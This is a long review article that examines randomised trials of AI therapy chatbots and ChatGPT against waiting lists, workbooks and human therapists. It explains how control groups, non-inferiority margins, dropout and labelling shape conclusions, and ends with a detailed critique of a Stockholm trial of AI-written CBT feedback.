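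Researchers usually create the waiting list in a trial, but *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial with people on a real one, for the Talking Therapies service of Britain's National Health Service in London. Some of them got Wysa, a therapy chatbot, while they waited. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points in the Wysa group and 2.59 points in the control group. A health service would want this comparison before offering a chatbot to people on its waiting list. However, the researchers randomised only 76 of the 625 people invited and then lost track of 30, so the near-identical averages are weak evidence about whether Wysa helps.

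### ChatGPT as the comparison

Therabot and the Swedish programs are therapy chatbots, so we can't assume their results apply to the assistants most people use. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* is more useful here because one of its groups used ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers analysed data from 147 adults: 44 assigned to ChatMind, a therapy app that steers each conversation towards a small practical step, 60 to ChatGPT, and 43 who only completed the assessments. The researchers told both AI groups to hold nine conversations over three weeks.

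The main depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, runs from 0 to 27. ChatMind users improved by 2.7 points more than the assessment-only group (an effect size of 0.47), and ChatGPT users by 2.5 points more (0.44). The effect size for ChatMind's advantage over ChatGPT was 0.03.

The same app, tested on the same people over the same three weeks, had an effect of either 0.47 or 0.03, depending on which group it was compared with. This is clearer evidence that the choice of comparison matters than we could get by comparing different trials. A company selling a therapy app would have little reason to publicise the smaller effect. The result doesn't prove that ChatMind and ChatGPT are equally good, because the interval around 0.03 ran from 0.39 in ChatGPT's favour to 0.46 in ChatMind's.

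The trial also wasn't quite a test of therapeutic technique, because only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. This was perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code and had a more rigid format. The researchers asked the ChatGPT group to talk to the assistant as if it were an AI therapist, three times a week, for at least ten minutes. That differs from ordinary use, such as turning to ChatGPT after an argument. The trial used models from the GPT-4o family in late 2024 and early 2025, and these are now several generations old.

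The advantage over no intervention is less certain than it first appears. Neither program significantly affected anxiety, wellbeing, or scores on a second questionnaire about the severity of depression and how much it interferes with life. Even on the PHQ-9, the gains were smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that the paper cites as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The researchers tested ChatMind only for a difference in the direction they expected. Its result would not have been significant in a conventional two-sided test with the same correction for testing several outcomes. The comparison between ChatGPT and the assessment-only group was exploratory and had no such correction. The paper also reports the ChatMind group's dropout rate inconsistently, as 36% in the text and 66% in a table.

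The "assessment-only" control group was effectively a waiting list, because everyone in the trial got access to ChatMind after three weeks, and this access was the only incentive for taking part. The group's PHQ-9 scores rose by 0.6 points, which accounts for about a quarter of the apparent benefit of both programs. The researchers also told this group not to use any chatbot for psychological help. That was sensible if the aim was to compare AI with no AI, but it makes the group less like the public, who can use ChatGPT whenever they like.

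### Books, workbooks and ELIZA

A two-week trial compared Woebot, a scripted CBT chatbot, with an e-book, which gives people information without a conversation. Woebot's advantage of 0.44 might come from its techniques, the conversation, or daily contact, or from people being more likely to open a chatbot than to finish a book.

A larger trial randomly assigned 540 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression to Limbic Care, a generative therapy app, or to a digital CBT workbook. People used the app more often and for longer, but symptoms improved by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests that getting people to use a program more doesn't necessarily improve their symptoms more. If researchers had compared the app with a waiting list, they might well have found a benefit and credited it to generative AI, when a workbook could have produced much the same benefit.

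Other researchers have used a second chatbot as the control, such as ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns what people type into questions. Eltahawy and colleagues (2023) compared Woebot with ELIZA, a mood-tracking app and educational material, and found no clear advantage for Woebot. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, pools two comparisons of MYLO with an active conversational control. MYLO is a chatbot that asks questions to help people see a problem differently. The pooled estimate for depression was 0.17 in the control's favour, with an interval from 0.91 in the control's favour to 0.58 in MYLO's.

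These results are too imprecise to show that ELIZA is as good as a therapy chatbot. They do leave open the possibility that much of the benefit of scripted chatbots comes from putting a problem into words and getting a response, even from a very crude program. This might not hold for generative chatbots, which are far better at conversation.

### A chatbot that beat group therapy

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, ran a much larger trial with a human treatment as one of the comparisons. The participants were 995 distressed university students in Israel. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, describes the three groups:

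- 336 students used Kai, a chatbot that combines open conversation with exercises from CBT and other therapies.
- 331 attended weekly 90-minute group therapy with licensed psychologists.
- 328 were on a waiting list, with access to Kai later.

After 12 weeks, anxiety on a scale from 0 to 21 had improved by about 2.2 points more with Kai than with either group therapy or the waiting list. Among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, HCPLive reports that 57.9% of Kai's users had dropped below that level, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. These results could be misread as showing that a chatbot outperformed psychologists.

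The scores in each group tell a less flattering story about the comparison. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, give them for 977 students in what appears to be the same trial:

| Group | Anxiety, start to finish | Depression, start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 to 6.3 | 7.6 to 6.7 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 to 8.7 | 8.2 to 7.9 |
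| Waiting list | 7.5 to 8.7 | 7.9 to 8.9 |

Anxiety rose as much in group therapy as on the waiting list. Kai's users improved by less than a point, and more than half of Kai's advantage came from anxiety rising in the other two groups. Shoshani told Dolan that the trial took place during a long period of national stress and regional instability. Keeping anxiety from rising is a real benefit at such a time, and a before-and-after study of Kai's users alone would have missed much of it. But group therapy had no measurable benefit for anxiety in this trial, so doing better than it doesn't show that Kai is as good as a therapy that works.

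Depression is a fairer test, because group therapy did beat the waiting list here, by 1.25 points, while Kai beat the waiting list by 1.9. The 0.65-point difference between them was not significant under the strict threshold the researchers had set for testing several outcomes, but the interval ran from 0.01 to 1.30 in Kai's favour, so there was no sign that Kai was worse. Kai therefore seems to have done about as well as a modestly effective group treatment, in students whose symptoms were mild on average and from whom the researchers had excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

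The two treatments took up similar amounts of time. Kai's users spent about 82 minutes a week on the platform, so a large imbalance in attention can't explain the result. The treatments did differ in when help came. Shoshani argues that anxiety builds up before exams and late at night, when no group is meeting. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, and it wouldn't explain why 12 weeks of group therapy had no effect on anxiety.

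The results also call for caution because Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes the platform, and because students rated their own symptoms and knew which treatment they were getting. Licensed clinicians reviewed conversations that the software flagged as signs of acute distress, so this was another test of a chatbot with human backup. Dolan also reports that Kai's users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, which could be good or bad depending on whether they still needed it. *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, in Psychiatric News, quotes the researchers' conclusion that such a program probably works best as an addition to care or an early intervention.

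An earlier trial compared Woebot with a clinician-led CBT group and reported that four weeks of the chatbot was non-inferior for depression. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* states that the trial report gave neither an effect size nor a significance test. Without either, the report does not adequately support its claim of non-inferiority.

### What happens when researchers pool the trials

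Meta-analyses reduce the influence of chance results in single trials, but they also combine trials that used different control conditions. Sohn and colleagues collected 39 randomised trials that compared chatbots with any kind of control. *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, an earlier review from 2023, also included avatars and virtual-reality characters. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers only CBT programs. The review most relevant to current technology appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026 and covers 20 trials of generative AI. Yesil (2026) summarises it in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*.

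Some of these reviews report a benefit as a negative number, because symptoms go down. In this table, positive numbers always favour the chatbot.

| Review | Depression (95% interval) | Anxiety (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, short-term | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.38) | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.36) |
| Sohn and colleagues | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |
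| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Generative AI review, from Yesil | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |

The average effect on depression is small to moderate, and well under half the effect Heinz and colleagues reported for Therabot. The effect on anxiety is less certain. Benefits may also fade. In longer-term results, the 2023 review's estimates fell to 0.16 for depression and 0.08 for anxiety, and the anxiety estimate was not significant.

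Generative chatbots don't yet have a better record in trials than the older kind, which choose from replies that people wrote in advance. The depression result in the generative AI review is fragile, because the interval widened to include zero (−0.04 to 0.46) when the reviewers used a stricter method that allows for uncertainty about how much the true effect varies between trials. They judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials with adolescents and young adults, found an average effect of 0.43 on depression for chatbots of all kinds, but the estimate for generative ones alone was too imprecise to be significant. Only eight of the trials in Sohn and colleagues' review used generative chatbots. The models improve faster than researchers can run and publish trials, so these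 averages come from mostly outdated programs, and newer ones could do better or worse.

### Why "no significant difference by control type" means little

Sohn and colleagues sorted the trials into three groups by control condition: waiting list or assessment only, information or attention, and other active treatments. They found no significant difference between the groups. This result doesn't show that it doesn't matter what a chatbot is compared with, or that 0.31 is the effect of chatbots in general.

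The main problem is a lack of data. The interval for all 38 depression trials extends about 0.15 on either side of the average. If the trials fell into three equal groups, it would extend about 0.25 on either side for each group and about 0.35 for the difference between two groups. If chatbot trials had a gap of about 0.3, as psychotherapy trials do, this analysis would more likely than not miss it. Sohn and colleagues make the same point about another of their null results. Longer trials had effects two or three times as large as shorter ones, but the difference was not significant, and they warn against treating the two as equivalent.

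The trials also differed in whom they recruited. Chatbots had an average effect on depression of 0.64 in people with a clinical condition, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in people recruited without regard to symptoms. If researchers tended to use waiting lists in trials of healthy students and active controls in trials of patients, the students would lower the waiting-list average and the patients would raise the active-control average. The two averages could then be equal even if waiting lists inflate the results. Randomisation within each trial doesn't rule this out, because control conditions were not randomly assigned to trials.

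Three reviews that report results by type of control give some hints about how the choice of control affects the results. In the review of university students, chatbots had an effect of 0.41 on depression against inactive or minimal controls, while MYLO showed no reliable benefit over another conversational program. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* reports an effect on anxiety of 0.28 against passive controls and 0.18 against active ones. The effect was smaller against active controls, as expected, but the difference was not significant. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* found that scripted chatbots had a barely significant effect of 0.29 on depression against groups that received nothing.

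None of these differences is strong evidence, and the first is based on five comparisons in total. If the conversion from psychotherapy also applies to chatbots, an effect of 0.41 against an inactive control would be about 0.1 against ordinary care if a fixed amount is subtracted, or 0.2 to 0.27 if the effect is reduced proportionally. Either would be a small benefit for an individual, but it could still be worthwhile if the program costs little, reaches millions of people and does no harm.

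### Who was in the trials, and who was counting harms?

The gap between 0.64 in clinical groups and 0.07 in the others matters when interpreting a null result. Sohn and colleagues suggest that it may partly reflect regression to the mean, but comparing randomised groups should largely remove that effect. A simpler explanation is that people who aren't depressed have few depressive symptoms to reduce.

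*AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports disappointing results in women during pregnancy or after birth. About one in eight women have depressive symptoms in this period. If the trial enrolled women regardless of their symptoms, most would have had little room to improve, and it might have missed a benefit for the minority who were struggling. The result would also mean something different if the chatbot was compared with good maternity care rather than with no care.

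Bias is another reason to treat 0.31 as an optimistic estimate. Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of their 39 trials at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. They also found signs of publication bias for depression, although the tests for it are unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

There is even less evidence on safety. In 23 of the 39 trials, the researchers reported no systematic safety monitoring and no data on adverse events. The Swedish trial excluded people at substantial risk of suicide and did not reassess suicide risk during treatment. The ChatMind researchers reported no safety incidents, but they relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards in one group and had excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. About a hundred people used AI for three weeks, so any harm that the programs cause only rarely would probably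 not have occurred during the trial.

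## What would show that an AI is as good as a therapist?

A trial that finds no significant difference between an AI and a therapist doesn't show that they are equally good, because the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. With ten people in each group, researchers would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about four times in five. If such a result counted as proof of equality, a company could make its chatbot appear to match a therapist by running a very small trial.

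*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of trials of remote care, found seven articles in which researchers tested for a difference and claimed non-inferiority when they didn't find a significant one. Researchers tested the result against a margin, as a claim of non-inferiority requires, in only nine articles.

### Putting the burden of proof on the AI

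In an ordinary trial, researchers start from the hypothesis that two treatments are equally good and look for evidence against it. In a non-inferiority trial, they start from the hypothesis that the new treatment is worse by an unacceptable amount. The threshold is the non-inferiority margin, M, which is the largest loss of benefit they agree in advance to tolerate. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), its guidance for drug companies, writes C for the benefit of the established treatment (the control) and T for the benefit of the treatment being tested:

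- Null hypothesis: C − T ≥ M
- Alternative hypothesis: C − T < M

The researchers calculate a 95% interval for C − T and compare its upper end with M. The upper end is the worst result for the AI that is still reasonably compatible with the data. If it is below M, they reject the null hypothesis and call the AI non-inferior. An AI that was truly worse by exactly M would pass this test by chance 2.5% of the time (a one-sided alpha of 0.025).

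The drawing shows six ways a trial could end. Each "o" is an estimate, and the brackets are the ends of its interval.

```
   AI better   0         M   AI worse
 [-----o-----] :         :                1  non-inferior, and better
         [-----o-----]   :                2  non-inferior
               :[--o--]  :                3  non-inferior, but worse
           [---:---o-----:-]              4  undecided
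               : [-----o-:---]            5  worse, perhaps by more than M
               :         : [-----o-----]  6  worse by more than M
```

Result 4 is the one people misreport as equality. The interval includes zero, so an ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the interval also includes losses larger than the margin. With a margin of 0.30 standard deviations, the invented AI that trailed therapists by 1 point would get this result, because its interval reached a loss of 2.7 points, or 0.45 standard deviations.

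In Result 3, the AI is both worse than the therapist and non-inferior, because "non-inferior" only means "not worse by more than M". Rief and Hofmann (2018) call this kind of result astonishing in *Some problems with non-inferiority tests in psychotherapy research*. The FDA warns that a successful non-inferiority trial will rarely justify calling two treatments equivalent or even similar.

### How many people does it take?

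Suppose an AI and a therapist really are equally good, and each group has n people. Measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2 ÷ n). To pass, the estimate plus 1.96 standard errors has to be below the margin. The estimate will vary by chance, so the margin must leave room for some bad luck. Another 0.84 standard errors gives the trial an 80% chance of passing, which is its power. Setting the margin equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and rearranging gives:

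n per group = 2(z_alpha + z_beta)² ÷ margin²

Here z_alpha is 1.96 and z_beta is 0.84. Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed. A margin of 0.30 requires about 175 people per group, and a margin of 0.23 requires about 297.

These figures assume that everyone provides a final score and that the AI is exactly as good as the therapist. If the AI is 0.10 standard deviations worse, which many patients might accept, it is only 0.20 from a margin of 0.30, and the trial needs 393 people per group. Most chatbot trials with a human comparison have been far smaller.

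### Where does the margin come from?

The margin is how much worse than therapy an AI can do and still pass. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline, limits the margin to the smallest benefit that the established treatment would reliably have over a placebo. If therapy reliably adds 0.4 standard deviations and the margin is 0.5, an AI with no effect could pass.

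The 2016 guidance explains how to calculate this. Researchers pool past trials of the established treatment against placebo and take the lower end of the 95% interval as a cautious estimate of its whole effect, which the FDA calls M1. They then use clinical judgement to choose a smaller margin, M2, based on how much of that effect it would be acceptable to lose. For example, an older drug for heart attacks prevented about 2.6 deaths per 100 patients, and the lower end of the interval was 2.1. Clinicians decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that 2.1, so the margin was 1.05 deaths per 100 patients.

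The same calculation is much less stable for psychotherapy, because the measured effect of therapy depends heavily on the control group. Preserving half of the average effect against a waiting list (0.95) gives a margin of 0.475, and a trial would need only 70 people per group. Half of the effect against care as usual (0.63) is 0.315, which needs 159 per group. Half of the most heavily corrected estimate (0.31) is 0.155, which needs 654. Weak control groups in old psychotherapy trials can therefore make it easier for an AI to pass a trial today. Using the lower ends of the intervals, as the FDA recommends, would make all three margins smaller.

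Many researchers don't justify their margins. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 articles in major medical journals, found that 98% stated a margin but only 45% justified it, and 8% based it on earlier trials or statistical reviews. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* found that only 47 of 273 margins were based on past evidence about the established treatment.

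A trial of technology-assisted CBT for depression around childbirth offers a better example of how to set the margin. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* reports that 77% of women had recovered with the established treatment in its original trial, compared with 47% without it. The researchers chose a margin of 10 percentage points, so the new version could lose about a third of the 30-point benefit and still count as equally good. They used the point estimate of the benefit rather than the lower end of its confidence interval, but readers can see how much benefit they were willing to give up.

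Psychotherapy researchers disagree about what margin is reasonable. *Equivalence and non-inferiority testing in psychotherapy research* (Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues, 2018) reports that proposals range from 0.24 to 0.60 and defends 0.25 as one of the strictest in use. Rief and Hofmann consider even 0.25 too generous. They point out that common medical drugs typically have an effect of 0.37 over placebo, so a treatment could lose two-thirds of an effect that size and still pass. They want a new treatment to keep at least 90% of the expected effect of the established one.

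| Margin | Where it comes from | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Median of 332 medical trials, cited by Leichsenring and colleagues | 63 |
| 0.30 | A Swedish trial of AI feedback, described below | 175 |
| 0.24 | Suggested smallest difference that matters in depression, cited by Leichsenring and colleagues | 273 |
| 0.05 | Rief and Hofmann's example for an expected effect of 0.50 | 6,280 |

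Leichsenring and colleagues object that the 90% rule would make non-inferiority trials of psychotherapy virtually impossible, and the last row suggests they are right. The rule would also mean rejecting treatments over differences that no patient would notice. But a lenient trial isn't more informative just because a strict one is hard to run. If researchers can only recruit enough patients for a margin of 0.50, they can only claim that the AI isn't worse by half a standard deviation, and for many therapies half a standard deviation would be most of the benefit.

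The right margin also depends on what the trial is meant to show. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) distinguishes absolute efficacy, meaning that a treatment is better than nothing, from relative efficacy, meaning that it is not unacceptably worse than an established treatment. A margin close to the whole effect of therapy can support only the claim that the AI is better than nothing. The claim that the AI is about as good as a therapist requires a smaller margin, chosen for a clinical reason.

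### A therapist who isn't helping

Suppose an AI and a therapist get almost identical results in a large trial. Both may have helped, or neither may have. Only a trial with assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference between treatments if there is one, can distinguish these possibilities. Finding that one treatment is better than another demonstrates this ability, but finding two treatments alike does not, so researchers who find no difference must use evidence from outside the trial to show that it could have detected one.

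The trial of the chatbot Kai shows why a comparison with therapy should also include a waiting list. In that trial, group therapy reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did. If the researchers had left out the waiting list and Kai had only matched group therapy, Kai would have looked as good as a psychologist without reducing anxiety any more than waiting did.

Without an untreated group, researchers have to assume that the established treatment worked as well in their trial as it did in the past, which is called the constancy assumption. It can fail if the patients are less ill than those in earlier trials, or if ordinary care has improved and therapy now adds less to it. Both FDA documents name depression and anxiety as conditions where the assumption is particularly risky. Even well-run trials of effective drugs for these conditions often fail to show a benefit over placebo, because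 people on placebo improve so much and so variably.

The European Medicines Agency recommends against running a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group where assay sensitivity is in doubt. It prefers a trial with three groups, which receive the new treatment, the established one or a placebo. In a psychotherapy trial, the placebo group could get a sham treatment, or the new treatment without the part under test. Leaving people without effective help would be an ethical problem, but a smaller one when the trial is short, nobody is in danger, and everyone gets treatment afterwards.

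The human treatment also has to work about as well as it usually does. Rief and Hofmann cite a trial comparing CBT with psychodynamic therapy in which only 22% of the CBT patients responded, against a typical 53%. The response rate for psychodynamic therapy was 16%. A treatment with a response rate near 22% would fall well short of CBT as therapists usually deliver it.

### How a careless trial can pass

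Running a trial carelessly usually makes it harder to show that a treatment works, but in a non-inferiority trial it can make it easier to conclude that the new treatment is about as good as the old one, because anything that makes the two groups' results more alike favors that conclusion.

Low adherence is the simplest way for a worse treatment to pass a non-inferiority trial. Suppose that therapy improves symptoms by 0.8 standard deviations more than no treatment, and an AI by 0.4. The AI is worse by 0.4 and should fail against a margin of 0.30. Now suppose that half the people in each group never start and get no benefit. The average benefits fall to 0.4 and 0.2, the difference falls to 0.2, and a large enough trial will find the AI non-inferior. Analysing everyone in the group they were assigned to, which is the cautious choice in an ordinary trial, doesn't solve this problem, because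 the averages then include the people who never started.

Poor measurement can also help a worse AI pass, but only if the researchers define the margin in standard deviations. Random error in a questionnaire spreads out people's scores, which increases the standard deviation and makes any real difference smaller relative to it. If half the variation in scores were error, a true difference of 0.40 standard deviations would shrink to about 0.28 and fall below a margin of 0.30. If the researchers fixed the margin in questionnaire points instead, the same error would widen the confidence interval and make the AI less likely to pass. The FDA makes this point about errors that add noise, so not every flaw favours non-inferiority.

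Other flaws more directly make the groups' results similar. People in both groups may be taking antidepressants or talking to ChatGPT, or may have such mild symptoms that neither treatment has much to improve. Rief and Hofmann add that some researchers fill in missing scores using data from the other group, which itself makes the groups look alike.

Leichsenring and colleagues reply that there is no good evidence that low response rates or poorly delivered therapy have biased psychotherapy trials towards finding non-inferiority. The arithmetic of the adherence example is hard to dispute, but they may be right that such problems have rarely changed a published conclusion. Readers can check a trial for these problems by looking at how many people completed each treatment and whether the therapists' patients improved as much as such patients usually do.

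### Losing a little each time

Once an AI has been shown to be about as good as therapists, researchers may be tempted to compare the next AI with it instead, because it is cheaper to provide than therapy. Repeating this can gradually lower the standard. Suppose therapy has an effect of 0.63 over usual care, the first AI is 0.20 worse than therapy, and each later AI is 0.20 worse than the one before. The first three AIs would have effects of 0.43, 0.23 and 0.03. Each is within a margin of 0.30 of what it was compared with, but the third is barely better than usual care.

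With 175 people per group, a product that was truly 0.20 worse would pass only about 15% of the time. But companies can run several trials or test several products, and others will then use the ones that pass by luck as the standard. Larger trials would make such a product more likely to pass, because a difference of 0.20 is within the margin.

Recalculating the margin from each new comparison treatment slows the decline but doesn't stop it. If each product has to keep at least half the effect of the one before, the effect can still fall from 0.63 to 0.08 in three generations. A review of published trials, cited by Leichsenring and colleagues, recommended a margin of 0.23 to protect against this decline. It is more reliable to keep comparing new products with the original treatment, or with a group that gets neither. AI companies replace their models every few months, so they have a reason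 to compare each version only with the last one.

### The Stockholm trial

The most direct attempt so far to apply this method to generative AI is a Swedish study, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026). It tested whether an AI could do one part of a therapist's work, writing feedback on homework, as well as a human. Participants followed a nine-week online CBT programme and got written feedback about once a week, after handing in their homework.

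The researchers randomly assigned 263 adults to six groups of 43 to 45 people. Two groups got feedback written by an AI, and two got feedback written by a human. Within each pair, the researchers told one group the truth about who wrote the feedback and told the other the opposite. A fifth group followed the programme without feedback, and the sixth was on a waiting list. The main outcome was the score on a social anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 68. Participants began at about 40.

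| What participants received | Assigned | Gave a final score | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme with AI feedback | 88 | 48 | 28.2 |
| Programme with human feedback | 88 | 48 | 24.2 |
| Programme without feedback | 44 | 20 | 24.4 |
| Waiting list | 43 | 37 | 40.0 |

Because so many people dropped out, the main analysis also used their weekly scores. It estimated that AI feedback was 1.15 points worse than human feedback (an effect size of 0.10), with a 95% interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. (The abstract gives this interval next to the effect size, but the figures are in points.) Since 5.91 is larger than the margin of 3.32 points (0.30 standard deviations), the trial did not establish non-inferiority (result 4 in the drawing).

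In an analysis of only the people with final scores, the AI was further behind, by 3.12 points (−1.24 to 7.48). Hlynsson and colleagues prefer the main analysis, since the people who stay to the end may be unusual. But the main analysis assumes that people's scores before they left are enough to predict how they would have done. With almost half the final scores missing, it's hard to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

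The trial had little chance of passing once it stopped early. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), gives a planned size of 480, with 160 people in each of the main comparison groups. The paper gives the smaller trial's power as 50 to 60%, but the standard error it reports suggests the chance of passing was closer to 28%, even if the two kinds of feedback were equally good. If the trial had found no difference between them, the interval around that estimate would have reached almost 4.8 points, so the AI would have had to do about 1.4 points better than the humans to pass.

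The researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which estimates how probable different sizes of effect are. It gave a 79% probability that the difference was within the margin in either direction, 17% that AI feedback was worse by more than the margin, and 4% that it was better by more than that. AI feedback is probably not much worse, but a 17% chance that it is would be too high for a health service that wanted to replace its therapists.

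Stockholm University announced the results in *AI or human?* (2026), under a heading that claims social anxiety improved "almost equally" whoever provided the support. The announcement gives final scores of about 28 with AI and 26 with therapists, although the people with therapists who answered averaged 24.2. Further down, Carlbring says the team has not shown that AI can replace psychologists.

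### What exactly did the AI match?

Even a clear pass would have supported a narrower claim than "AI is as good as a therapist", because a licensed psychologist reviewed every AI message before it went out. The psychologist never changed one, which suggests that the drafts were good, or possibly that the review was light. Either way, the result doesn't apply to an AI whose messages no one reviews.

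Most of the people who wrote the human feedback were less qualified than the word "therapist" implies. Ten of the 13 were psychology students in their last semester of clinical training, and three were licensed psychologists. This may be realistic for online CBT in Sweden, but it means the study compared an AI whose work was checked by a licensed psychologist with a group of mostly trainees.

The AI also had structured support that someone typing a worry into ChatGPT doesn't get. According to the ISRCTN registry, it drew on the treatment manual and each participant's weekly symptom scores and earlier homework, and its messages were about 200 to 350 words long. It ran on OpenAI models, the last of which was GPT-5.1.

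The paper concludes that AI feedback worked "without greater harm", which repeats the mistake of treating the lack of a significant difference as evidence of equality. Participants reported an average of 4.4 negative effects with AI and 3.7 with humans. The interval for the difference ran from 0.6 fewer negative effects with AI to 2.0 more, and the researchers did not set a margin for how much extra harm would be acceptable.

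The trial's late registration is another weakness. The researchers describe the margin as specified in advance, but they registered the trial on 9 April 2026, after recruitment had begun in August or September 2025. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to prove that the data didn't influence the choice. Nothing suggests that this happened here, and a team choosing a margin to suit its results would presumably have chosen one that those results met. Carlbring has received honoraria from OpenAI, which the paper discloses.

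### Did the feedback help at all?

Unlike most comparisons with therapists, the Stockholm trial included a group that got everything except the feedback. This allowed a direct test of assay sensitivity, and the result was discouraging. People who got feedback ended up 0.96 points worse than people who got none, with an interval from 6.60 points worse to 4.69 points better.

The researchers had expected feedback to improve the outcome by 0.46 standard deviations, or about 5.1 points, and the interval just excludes a benefit that large. But only 20 people in the self-help group gave a final score, so this is weak evidence that feedback is useless. Hlynsson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which human guidance helped. If human feedback added nothing in this trial, though, AI feedback could match it without providing any benefit.

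People in the five treatment groups ended up 13.6 points lower than those on the waiting list, an effect size of 1.23, so the trial could clearly detect the benefit of the programme. But all five groups had the same exercises, so this difference doesn't show whether the feedback helped. People who got meaningless encouragement from an AI might also have done much better than the waiting list, because they would still have been doing CBT.

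The margin looks too generous for the same reason. Even if feedback had the expected benefit of 0.46, a margin of 0.30 would let the AI lose about two-thirds of that benefit and still pass. In the trial of depression around childbirth, the new treatment could lose only one-third. To keep half of the expected benefit, the margin would have to be 0.23, which would require final scores from 297 people per group. If 45% of participants dropped out again, the researchers would need to recruit about 545 per group, or somewhat fewer if they used the weekly scores well.

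Stockholm University reports that the team is planning a larger study. It would be sensible to test first whether human feedback improves on the programme alone. If it doesn't, no margin can be justified, and the cheapest way to treat more people would be to offer the programme without any feedback.

### Does it matter what people are told?

People who expect less from a machine than from a human may improve less with it, and a trial will then measure the effect of their expectations along with the effect of the AI's quality. The false labels in the Stockholm trial were meant to separate these two effects.

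Before treatment, the researchers asked 349 applicants how credible the programme would be with feedback from a human and with feedback from an AI. About 74% found it more credible with a human, and 14% with an AI. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that gives good reason to think this difference in expectations could affect the results. Patients with social anxiety took the antidepressant escitalopram, and the response rate among those who believed it was a placebo with side effects was less than a third of the rate among those who knew what it was.

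In the Stockholm trial, the label made no detectable difference. People told that an AI wrote their feedback ended up 0.73 points better than people told that a human did, with an interval from 5.52 points better to 4.06 points worse. The label also had no clear effect on how they rated their relationship with whoever was writing to them. These intervals are as wide as the ones for the feedback itself, so they don't show that labels are unimportant.

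The labels were also not very convincing. At the end, participants rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human):

| Who wrote the feedback | Told it was a human | Told it was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 58 | 30 |
| AI | 35 | 22 |

People who got AI feedback labelled as human still leaned towards thinking it came from an AI. Everyone had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them, which was ethically necessary but must have made them suspicious. The label also applied only to the feedback, and if the feedback made little difference, its label could hardly make a bigger one. In the escitalopram experiment, by contrast, the label applied to the whole treatment.

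Carlbring suggests that people's expectations may be more of a barrier to using AI than how well the treatment works. Expectations are plausibly a barrier, since people did expect less of AI. But the suggestion also assumes that AI feedback works as well as human feedback, which the trial did not establish.

An honest service would offer patients either AI feedback labelled as AI or human feedback labelled as human. Adding the effect of the source to the effect of the label estimates the difference between these two options. By this estimate, AI feedback is about 0.4 points worse, with an uncertainty of roughly 7 points in either direction, more than twice the margin.

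## How do AI replies compare with those of trained clinicians?

Trials that compare AI with therapists are slow and expensive, so most comparisons rate written replies without involving patients. The AI's replies usually score about as high as the clinicians' or higher, but they do worse when the person writing is suicidal or has delusions.

### Which replies do people prefer?

For *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025), Hatch, Goodman and colleagues wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy and asked 13 experts, mostly clinical psychologists, to respond to them. The experts knew they were competing with ChatGPT and had a month to write. They then voted on one another's replies, and only the favourite for each scene was used in the comparison. The researchers picked ChatGPT's best replies in a similar way.

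A panel of 830 US adults could barely tell therapists' replies from ChatGPT's. They correctly identified therapists' replies 56% of the time and ChatGPT's 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They rated ChatGPT's replies slightly higher on qualities such as empathy and cultural competence (27.7 versus 26.1 on a scale from 5 to 35).

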